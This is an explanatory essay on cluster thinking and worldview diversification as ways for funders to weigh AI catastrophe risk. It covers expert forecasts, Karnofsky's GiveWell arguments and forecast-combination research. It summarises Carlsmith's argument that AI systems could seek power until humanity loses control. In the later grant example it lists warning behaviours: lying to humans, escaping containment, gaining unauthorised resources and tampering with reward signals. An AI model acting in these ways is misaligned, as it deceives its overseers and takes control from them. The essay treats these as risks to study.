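# Cluster thinking and worldview diversification: acting on AI risk when expert intuitions cannot be checked

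## Why confident judgments about AI risk cannot be checked

Cluster thinking and worldview diversification are two methods of making decisions under deep uncertainty. Cluster thinking weighs the conclusions of several separate perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. In worldview diversification, a funder puts substantial money behind each of several plausible worldviews, each a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and method that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, proposed both methods. Both apply to decisions about how much to spend on AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of its future.

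People who have studied the risk of an AI catastrophe for years hold confident views that cannot all be right. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about such catastrophes that would show whose view to trust, but funders still have to approve or decline grants.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a funder can afford only one of two grants. The first buys malaria nets and will almost certainly save 1,000 lives, so its expected value is about 1,000 lives. The second pays for AI safety research. If an AI catastrophe is coming, it will kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of everyone alive, and the research has one chance in 100,000 of preventing it.

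Someone whose credence in the catastrophe is 0.05 multiplies 0.05 by one in 100,000 and gets one chance in two million that the research saves those 800 million people. The research then has an expected value of 400 lives, which is lower than that of the nets. At a credence of 0.25, the expected value of the research rises to 2,000 lives and exceeds that of the nets. The two grants have the same expected value at a credence of 0.125.

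The one-in-100,000 figure is also a guess, and doubling it would double the answer. But the public argument is about the credence in catastrophe, nicknamed "p(doom)". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the term has suddenly gone mainstream and suspects that people use a made-up number because there are too many considerations behind it to hold in mind.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

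Experts are the natural source for the missing number, and psychologists know a fair amount about when expert intuition is reliable. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment fails, and Gary Klein, who studied people such as fire commanders whose intuitions succeed, tried to map their disagreement and found less of it than they had expected. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Such skill can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through practice with feedback.

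Nurses in neonatal intensive care can satisfy both conditions. Infants who are about to become gravely ill show early signs, and a nurse who has watched many infants learns which signs matter. Some nurses detected infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders have fewer reliable signs to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already have moved. An environment can still be regular when chance plays a part, as in poker, where players often lose good bets but learn over many hands to tell them from bad ones.

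Confidence is no substitute for either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt convinced. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, whatever its quality. People can therefore be very confident when their evidence is thin and repetitive. Kahneman and Klein advise evaluating a judgment by the environment and the expert's history of learning its rules, not by how confident the expert sounds.

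### Why forecasts of AI catastrophe fail both conditions

Kahneman and Klein use long-range political forecasting as their example of an environment without enough regularity. In Philip Tetlock's long study, highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein explained by saying that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 is the same kind of task with extra unknowns. It depends on what systems people will build, what those systems will do, and how companies and governments will respond. There are no earlier cases from which anyone could have learned the cues.

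In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that nobody can score those forecasts because AGI has not arrived. Any catastrophe that such systems might cause is further off still. Forecasters build track records on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given year, but that skill may not carry over to vague questions about distant decades.

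Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.1%, and each risk is spread evenly over 75 years. The first then gives about a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years, and the second gives nearly 100%. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would, after a decade without catastrophe, favour the second by only 50.7% to 49.3%. If the first forecaster expects most of the danger to come late, that decade is even weaker evidence against their estimate.

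Forecasts can also make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. Because the physician did not wash between patients, the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent and may speed development, while other forecasts may provoke regulation. If a warning led to effective precautions, the predicted harm would not occur, and the warning would later seem mistaken.

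People who worry about AI often have arguments, not just the kind of intuition Kahneman and Klein wrote about. Others can inspect these arguments step by step, which makes some errors easier to catch, but the arguments depend on questions that nobody has settled. Sarma and colleagues name several, including whether enlarging present systems will be enough to reach AGI and how quickly capabilities will grow after that. They observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Someone must still judge how probable each step of an argument is. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, calls such figures wild guesses that express a gut feeling.

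### How far apart the estimates are

The most recent systematic figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also polls members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

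In April and May 2026 the panel answered questions about the arrival of AGI, defined as a system on commercial sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047. Experts disagreed a good deal around these medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that across the panel's early questions,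 about half of all variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A few weeks later the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' median estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it advances rapidly.

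Other surveys show the spread better. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers from a 2023 survey. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters answered questions about disasters from any cause. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group were all domain experts, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters.

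| Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Concerned experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% |
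| Sceptics, same study | The same | 0.12% |
| Domain experts, 2022 (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*) | Human extinction from any cause, by 2100 | Median 6% |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | The same | Median 1% |

Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more widely. Axios lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no figure but calls the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

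Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported in June 2026 that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, far above the panel's 0.3% by 2030. But that study set a far lower bar than the panel did. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Selection also matters, because experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, as the study's full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns.

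Differing definitions cannot explain why two groups, 22 people in all, gave the same event probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170. If we use those probabilities in the earlier example, ignoring that they refer to a worse disaster, the research grant is worth 1,600 lives by one group's estimate and about ten by the other's, compared with 1,000 for the nets. No one knows which group deserves more weight. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for ranking AI researchers' knowledge of the subject above superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting, or the reverse.

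AI systems may not provide an independent check on these judgments. By 2026 they had matched top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers are still working out how far this success extends to unusual questions, and that both humans and AI systems have kept underestimating AI progress. When Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers were much closer together than the researchers' answers, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written.

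### Four ways to act anyway

A funder can act on its own credence. This allows it to be decisive, and deferring to others would still require judging whom to defer to. But as Kahneman and Klein pointed out, a person's confidence is poor evidence that their credence is any good. Equally informed people also hold very different credences.

Averaging everyone's credences, which sounds more modest, still requires deciding whom to include and which average to use. For the 1,321 researchers, the choice of average alone determines whether the research grant beats the nets. The grant is worth about 1,300 lives using their mean of 16.2%, which is more than the nets, but only 400 using their median of 5%, which is less.

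Cluster thinking limits the influence of any single calculation. Suppose someone argues that a catastrophe would also prevent the births of future generations, and that this multiplies the stakes by a million. The credence at which the research is as valuable as the nets then falls from one in eight to one in eight million, and hardly anyone's doubts are strong enough to change the result. A cluster thinker would treat this calculation as one perspective among several, at the risk of giving too little weight to an argument that happens to be right.

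The funder can instead divide the money, as in worldview diversification. Suppose half the money buys half the result. At a credence of 0.05, an even split in the example saves 700 lives, compared with 1,000 for the better option and 400 for the worse one. At a credence of 0.25, it saves 1,500, compared with 2,000 and 1,000. The split is never the best or worst choice here, so its appeal depends on how little the funder trusts itself to pick correctly.

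### The funder that had to choose

Open Philanthropy faced this problem with an unusually large budget. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the organisation, known in an earlier form as GiveWell Labs, in 2011, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Their fortune has supplied most of the money it has given away. Alexander Berger, its chief executive since 2023, joined to research global public health and was at first a little sceptical of the interest in AI.

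Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* acknowledges that a small donor with a strong conviction can reasonably back a single cause. An organisation that can support several causes at a meaningful scale has to decide how much to give each one, which means weighing lives saved now against lives in the future, and animal suffering against human suffering. Coefficient Giving holds that more evidence would not settle these questions, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about values and how to compare very different kinds of good. Funding AI safety also depended on a forecast that nobody could check. Berger told Smith that the organisation began working on AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found it weird, because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". It also became a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare.

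## Cluster thinking: limiting how much one argument can decide

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began. In 2014 he wrote GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* to explain why GiveWell was seriously considering work on global health, animal suffering, global catastrophes and American intellectual property law all at once, which puzzled some readers. GiveWell had never settled how much animal suffering or the far future matters. People with firm answers to those questions tended to put one cause above everything else or dismiss it entirely.

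Karnofsky contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one explicit model, takes a best guess at each step and accepts what follows. In cluster thinking, the person consults several separate perspectives. A perspective may be a detailed model or something as crude as "plans like this one have usually gone badly". The method comes down to five steps:

1. List the perspectives that bear on the choice.
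2. Note which option each one favours.
3. Judge how robust each one is.
4. Limit the influence of the uncertain ones, however much they suggest is at stake.
5. Weigh the verdicts against each other and choose.

Robustness is how likely a perspective's conclusion is to hold up given more information and better thinking. A precise estimate may not be robust, because someone can calculate a figure to three decimal places from assumptions that will soon be rejected. The judgment that a well-tested vaccine saves children's lives is rough, but it will probably hold up. Karnofsky admits that he has not sharply defined robustness.

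Cluster thinkers also tend to practise regression to normality, which means they demand more robust support for conclusions with stranger practical implications. One way to do this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives they weigh, though critics doubt that normality is a neutral starting point.

### A vaccine charity against space colonisation

Karnofsky's main example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

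A sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar and then discounts the estimates. The thinker cuts Charity A's estimate by 50% because costs may be higher and evidence weaker than they look, and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. The thinker cuts Charity B's estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record. Together, these successive discounts leave a quarter of A's estimate and one part in 8,000 of B's.

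The discounts are therefore 2,000 times as heavy for B as for A. But if colonising space would make room for trillions of people, the original estimate for B can easily be more than 2,000 times the estimate for A. B then still has the higher estimate after discounting, as it does in Karnofsky's example.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses A. The calculation for A gives a very good result and is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily in A's favour. The calculation for B gives a better result, but the thinker has little confidence in it, so it counts only slightly for B. The thinker is also fairly confident that A is the better organisation, that experts favour it, and that similar charities have done well.

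Both thinkers calculate expected values and listen to experts. The sequence thinker turns expert opinion into an 80% discount on B's value, so B can still come out ahead if its estimated value is large enough. The cluster thinker weighs expert opinion separately, so no number in the calculation for B can cancel it. The two methods agree when a calculation is robust enough, because expert opinion and the record of similar cases, which Karnofsky calls outside views, are often wrong too, and a solid calculation should outweigh them.

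### Why "100,000 times" counts for no more than "ten times"

Suppose a shaky argument concludes that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. According to the GiveWell essay, a cluster thinker would give the argument no more weight than if the figure were ten.

Although a larger figure means that more is at stake, it shouldn't give the argument more influence, because the figure is a product of the same shaky reasoning. If the reasoning contains a serious mistake, we can learn very little about either cause from the figure, and a mistake can produce 100,000 as easily as ten. Karnofsky compares this with a forecasting program that combines several models. If one model's output differed from the others' by a factor of ten billion, the programmers would look for a coding error before they concluded that the output reflected something ten billion times as important.

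A fixed percentage discount does not solve the problem. Taking 99% off the two claims turns 100,000 into 1,000 and ten into a tenth, so the first still dominates. Anyone making the argument can overcome the discount by finding a reason to claim a larger number. To prevent this, the discount has to grow with the claim, as it does when the argument's influence is capped. Karnofsky also published a formula meant to justify the cap, but the formula has its own problems.

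Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected in the comments that certainty should not be the only thing that counts. Even if it is quite certain that an action would be rude or break company policy, a speculative worry about a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh that. Karnofsky replied that certainty only limits how much weight a perspective can have. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly. Rudeness is certain but trivial, so it carries little weight. A worry about a meltdown can therefore outweigh it if at least moderately well founded, but an extremely uncertain argument still cannot decide the matter, even when the stakes are enormous.

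Another commenter, Robert Wiblin, thought this was a serious fault. In his example, people who believe the solar system is all there is give a space colonisation charity top marks for its potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity already has top marks, so neither its score nor the decision changes. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but fails in the cases that matter most, and so may do worse on average. Karnofsky disagreed and said that an ideal reasoner might react to the discovery in just this way, but neither of them had data. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI because, if the most alarming argument is right, the cap does harm in the case where the loss is greatest.

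### An AI grant judged both ways

The essay contains no AI example, so the one below and its weights are invented. The example returns to the choice between the malaria nets, which save about 1,000 lives, and the AI safety research.

The long argument for catastrophe comes mostly from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had come true. By 2070, it becomes possible to build AI systems that can plan and understand how power would help them (65%). People have strong incentives to build them (80%). Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%). Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%). The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power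 (40%), and that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

At 5%, the research is worth 400 lives, which is less than the nets. The argument about future generations multiplies the stakes by a million, so the research is then worth 400 million lives. If a cautious sequence thinker divides this by 2,000, the extra penalty in the space example, the research is still worth 200,000 lives, far more than the nets.

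The probability of catastrophe hardly affects this result. In 2023, superforecasters reviewed the same six steps for the company Good Judgment and put the overall probability at 1%. At that probability, the discounted value of the research is still 40,000 lives.

A cluster thinker might set out the same decision like this, with weights from 1 to 3:

| Perspective | Option it favours | Robustness | Weight |
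|---|---|---|---|
| Long argument, including future generations | Research | Low | 1 |
| Expert opinion | Nets | Medium | 2 |
| Past warnings about technology | Nets | Low | 1 |
| Observed behaviour of AI models | Research | Medium | 2 |
| Evidence about the nets | Nets | High | 3 |

Expert opinion favours the nets by a modest margin. At the expert panel's median estimate, also 5%, the research is worth the same 400 lives, and even at the panel's 10% estimate for a world of rapid AI progress, it is worth only 800. The experts still take the danger seriously. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. But the survey did not ask them about grants, and they disagree widely, so their opinion gets a medium weight.

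The failure of past predictions that a new technology would end civilisation is weaker evidence against new warnings than it looks. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record can contain only false alarms and disasters that people averted. Warnings of lesser harms have sometimes been right, and Carlsmith points to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, and the problem remains unsolved. This example shows how people respond to a correct warning, but finding out how often warnings are correct would require counting the false ones too.

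Carlsmith also lists behaviour that would be worrying in early AI systems, such as lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and tampering with their reward signals. Suppose the funder has confirmed reports of several of these. The reports are direct observations, which the long argument lacks, and they bear on its step about how hard it is to build safe systems. But misbehaviour in a test is still far from a catastrophe. An absence of such reports would be less reassuring for more capable systems because, as Carlsmith argues, those systems would be better at predicting what humans will notice and correct.

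The nets win by 6 to 3. Larger stakes would not change the score, even if somebody argued that the future is a billion times as important as the present instead of a million times. But if better evidence about the probability raised the experts' median estimate above 12.5%, their opinion would favour the research, which would then win by 5 to 4.

The example also shows that the method is somewhat crude. An expert estimate of 12% counts fully for the nets and one of 13% counts fully for the research, although the two are almost the same. A careful cluster thinker would give a near tie very little weight. The weights are guesses, as the factor of a million was, but no weight can exceed 3, so one bad guess can have only a limited effect on the result.

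### How one bad step ruins a chain

Karnofsky's first reason for cluster thinking is that a single missing or misjudged step can make a chain of reasoning fail badly. The GiveWell essay illustrates this with economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

Hanson listed ten conditions for revival through cryonics. Among them, civilisation must survive and keep advancing, the cryonics organisation must keep the body frozen, the freezing must preserve the relevant details of the brain, and, last, the person must identify with a computer simulation of their brain. Hanson gave nine conditions an 80% chance each and the other, that scientists would have workable models of brain cells, 50%. The product is 6.7%. Hanson reckoned that for someone earning $50,000 a year, even a 5% chance of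 revival was worth about $125,000, roughly the price of the most expensive cryonics then available.

If the probability of one of the 80% conditions should really be one in 100,000, the overall chance falls below one in a million and is worth about $2 by Hanson's reckoning. Such disagreements are plausible. One reader accepted the same ten conditions but gave the models of brain cells a 0.1% chance and several other conditions much lower odds than Hanson did. That reader's figures multiply to about one in seven million. Bryan Caplan, another economist, questioned the last condition. On Econlib in 2010, he contrasted a 5% chance of reviving Hanson with a 5% chance of creating "a mere computer simulation" and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson himself.

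One way to make such chains more careful is to estimate the chance of each failure on the assumption that none of the earlier ones happened, as Jeff Kaufman did in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011). This prevents double counting when, for example, the collapse of society would also bankrupt the cryonics company, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody has thought of.

Karnofsky expects such corrections usually to push people back towards ordinary behaviour. That makes sense for cryonics, where each newly discovered condition is one more thing that has to go right. For AI catastrophe, a chain of steps can give an estimate that is too high if it omits a condition, or too low if it omits another route to catastrophe. Carlsmith treats the result of his six steps as a lower bound because they may omit such routes. He also warns that arguments with many steps can be biased towards low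 numbers, because people are reluctant to put any single step close to 100% and multiplying several cautious figures gives a very small one. The superforecasters' answers suggest that this does happen, since multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Fragile chains are therefore a good reason to distrust the figure for AI risk, but not to assume that the true figure is lower.

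### Fallible judges and unforeseen effects

Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Discounting that value for drunkenness would not help, because the person would choose the size of the discount while drunk. The person should instead refuse to do anything strange and dangerous until sober, regardless of the calculation. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this rule suits nearly everyone, since people easily overestimate how rational they are. An amateur stock trader, for example, should assume that a clever argument for beating the market is probably wrong. Karnofsky extends the point to violent political movements that excuse obvious harm now with speculative benefits later, since worse means require a more robust case for the ends.

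The weakness of this reasoning is that the same fallible person judges how robust an argument is. Karnofsky concedes that a fanatic may consider a doctrine extremely robust. A limit on an argument's influence protects people best when they set it before hearing the argument, or when somebody else sets it.

Helen Toner pointed out another danger in the comments on the GiveWell essay. Someone who weighs many perspectives looks very much like someone who rationalises, producing a new argument whenever they lose one. Beckstead shared the worry and thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fails. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart and said he often mistook each for the other. If a funder turns down an AI safety grant because the argument "did not carry much weight", that judgment is hard to refute, and any mistake in it may be hard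 to detect.

Another reason is that a model can include only the outcomes someone has listed, while Karnofsky expects most of a donation's impact to come through channels the donor never considered. He believes that expert opinion and ordinary moral rules are often good guides to these unlisted outcomes, but this is his impression, and he gives no data. The point about unforeseen effects applies to AI safety grants, which might, for example, train people who later speed up AI development. It is much less clear whether these guides work there, since they come from experience with more familiar activities.

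Karnofsky also thinks cluster thinking encourages learning. Sequence thinkers tend to argue about the one or two numbers that dominate their model, such as the value of colonising space, and those are often the hardest to learn about. Cluster thinkers can make progress by investigating any of several perspectives. He expected this argument to convince fewer readers than his other arguments for cluster thinking.

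### The evidence from combined forecasts

Karnofsky's most testable reason is that successful forecasters already work this way. They combine several models and stop any one from dominating. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many.

Part of the benefit of averaging forecasts is arithmetic. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%, and it occurs. They score 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. The average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, though it can easily score worse than the best of them, as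 it does here. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the expected pattern for an AI forecasting system on 1,610 questions. Error fell sharply as the number of forecasts averaged rose from one to five, and modestly from five to fifteen.

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts. In a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, a simple average of several forecasting methods beat the individual methods. Researchers later devised elaborate ways to weight the forecasts, but simple averages have been surprisingly hard to beat. In the M4 competition, whose results were published in 2020, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall.

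Studies of AI forecasters show the limits more clearly. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested 1,121 pairs that excluded each group's best forecaster. The simple average of a pair did at least as well as both members in 65.7% of cases, but it matched or beat the group's best forecaster in only 6.2%. When the researchers used half of the questions to learn how much weight to give each member and tested those weights on the other half, the two figures rose to 95.7% and 28.1%.

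Other combinations have done worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on predicting the success of business ventures, in which the best language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best human's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67. Combinations of all 20 models, of the humans, and of everyone together also did worse than the best model alone. Only a pairing of two very strong models did better, at 0.77, and the gain was not statistically significant.

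*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several language models with prices on the prediction market Manifold. On 208 questions, the models' average had an error score of 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The market's final prices scored 0.098. Those prices reflected news from after the models' training, but the models' error was still about twice the market's when compared with prices from August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended. A market price also combines many judgments, so the study compared two combinations and found the better informed one more accurate.

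These results suggest that combining forecasts is a good policy for someone who, like a funder facing AI risk, cannot tell which forecaster is best. The arithmetic of averaging holds even if no one ever learns the answer, so it applies to questions about human extinction too. The larger gains that Peng and colleagues found require known answers, because the weights came from questions that had already resolved.

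In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, weighting people by their accuracy on short-term questions would have done little to help a funder settle who was right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, though it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. But participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

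The tournament also showed an error that averaging cannot remove, because both groups of forecasters erred in the same direction. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also guessed too low. The machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not stopped underestimating progress. Wang and colleagues expect little benefit from combining forecasts that rely on much the same information, and people who study AI risk have often read the same arguments. A cluster thinker should therefore treat expert opinion on AI as less robust than one would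 expect from the number of experts.

This research also differs from Karnofsky's method because it averages probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In an average of 100 forecasts, no single forecaster can move the result by more than one percentage point. Estimates of value have no such limit, so one large estimate can determine almost the whole average. For example, the average of 1,000 lives and 400 million lives is about 200 million. Simply averaging estimates of value would therefore let one argument decide the result, which cluster thinking is meant to prevent.

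Some forecasting tools resemble Karnofsky's limit. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme forecasts, and a winsorised mean pulls them in to the nearest remaining value. Wang and colleagues cite research in which both looked appealing when forecasts varied widely. This is the best empirical support for limiting extreme perspectives, but it comes from forecasts of quantities that people could later measure, judged by scores that give little weight to rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0025. In the grant example, the same disagreement changes the value of the research fiftyfold, from 400 lives to eight.

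### What sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky believes the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. He thinks most people defer far too much to what is normal, though people in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, defer too little. Someone who sets conventional wisdom aside and follows an argument to its end can find ideas that a cluster thinker would never produce.

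Explicit arguments are also easier to discuss because others can question each step, whereas a cluster thinker often cannot say exactly which past experiences led to a judgment. Karnofsky writes that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates have probably been more useful for making its staff examine and debate their views than for showing that one charity is better than another.

Karnofsky also credits sequence thinking with deeper understanding. Cluster thinkers often hold sensible views on subjects they know little about but improve less with study, while sequence thinkers may begin with naive questions and end up knowing more. For Karnofsky, deep understanding includes the ability to make good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, where patterns from familiar ones do not help. This concession is important for AI because systems more capable than people would create an extremely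 unfamiliar situation, so outside views may be least reliable just where a cluster thinker would depend on them.

In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky says he had given too little weight to some explicit arguments because he did not realise how much work lay behind them. His examples are the case for giving to poor countries and the views of people concerned with the long-term future about the worst global risks, both of which first struck him as naive chains of logic. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should therefore do more than point out that nobody has found a flaw. They should show that the estimates have survived serious investigation, or that quite different arguments lead to the same conclusion.

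Karnofsky explores with sequence thinking and makes his final choice with cluster thinking. He allows an exception for promising new ideas, which he thinks are usually flawed but often contain an important insight. It can be worth backing one if the support helps people test and improve the idea and does not get in the way of better bets. For example, GiveWell's first estimates of the cost of saving a life were far too optimistic, but donors who followed its early recommendations helped it become a better evaluator. In the invented AI case, a funder could use this exception to pay for the research even though the nets won by 6 to 3, if the research would show whether the danger is real. He also wrote that an organisation with a lot of money to direct can reasonably support several causes at once, even when the assumptions that favour one contradict those that favour another.

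## The formula behind the limit and the inconsistencies it can produce

Karnofsky also looked for a formula that would justify limiting the influence of uncertain arguments. His first attempt, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), uses the example of online reviews. An average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviewers is a better recommendation for a restaurant than 5 stars from three. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

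The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what a person believes before seeing the evidence on a particular case. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten of them instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed the site had once used more, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when it changed the number. A funder with a prior about charities must also choose how much weight to give it but, unlike BeerAdvocate, doesn't know the average score.

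### Weighting each estimate by its uncertainty

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, extended the idea to any number of perspectives. Each perspective i gives an estimate, eᵢ, of an action's value. Karnofsky imagines a better version of that perspective, which he might reach with more information and intelligence. He doesn't know what its estimate would be, so he treats that estimate as a probability distribution centred on eᵢ. The standard deviation, uᵢ, measures how far the better estimate is likely to be from eᵢ, so a robust perspective has a small uᵢ. If the distribution is normal (a bell curve), there is about a 68% chance that the better estimate lies within uᵢ of eᵢ.

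The height of each bell curve at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − eᵢ)²/2uᵢ²). If the perspectives err independently, one standard way to combine them is to multiply the curves together. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is another bell curve, which peaks where the sum of (x − eᵢ)²/uᵢ² is smallest. There the derivative is zero, so Σ(x − eᵢ)/uᵢ² = 0. Solving for x gives the rule:

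Combined value = Σ(eᵢ/uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/uᵢ²)

This is a weighted average in which each estimate has weight 1/uᵢ², so doubling an estimate's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. The prior can be one of the perspectives. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, which represents an average charity, and a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a charity is worth 10, the combined value is 8 when the claim has an error of 0.5, 5 when the error is 1, and about 0.1 when the error is 10.

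### When a larger claim counts for less

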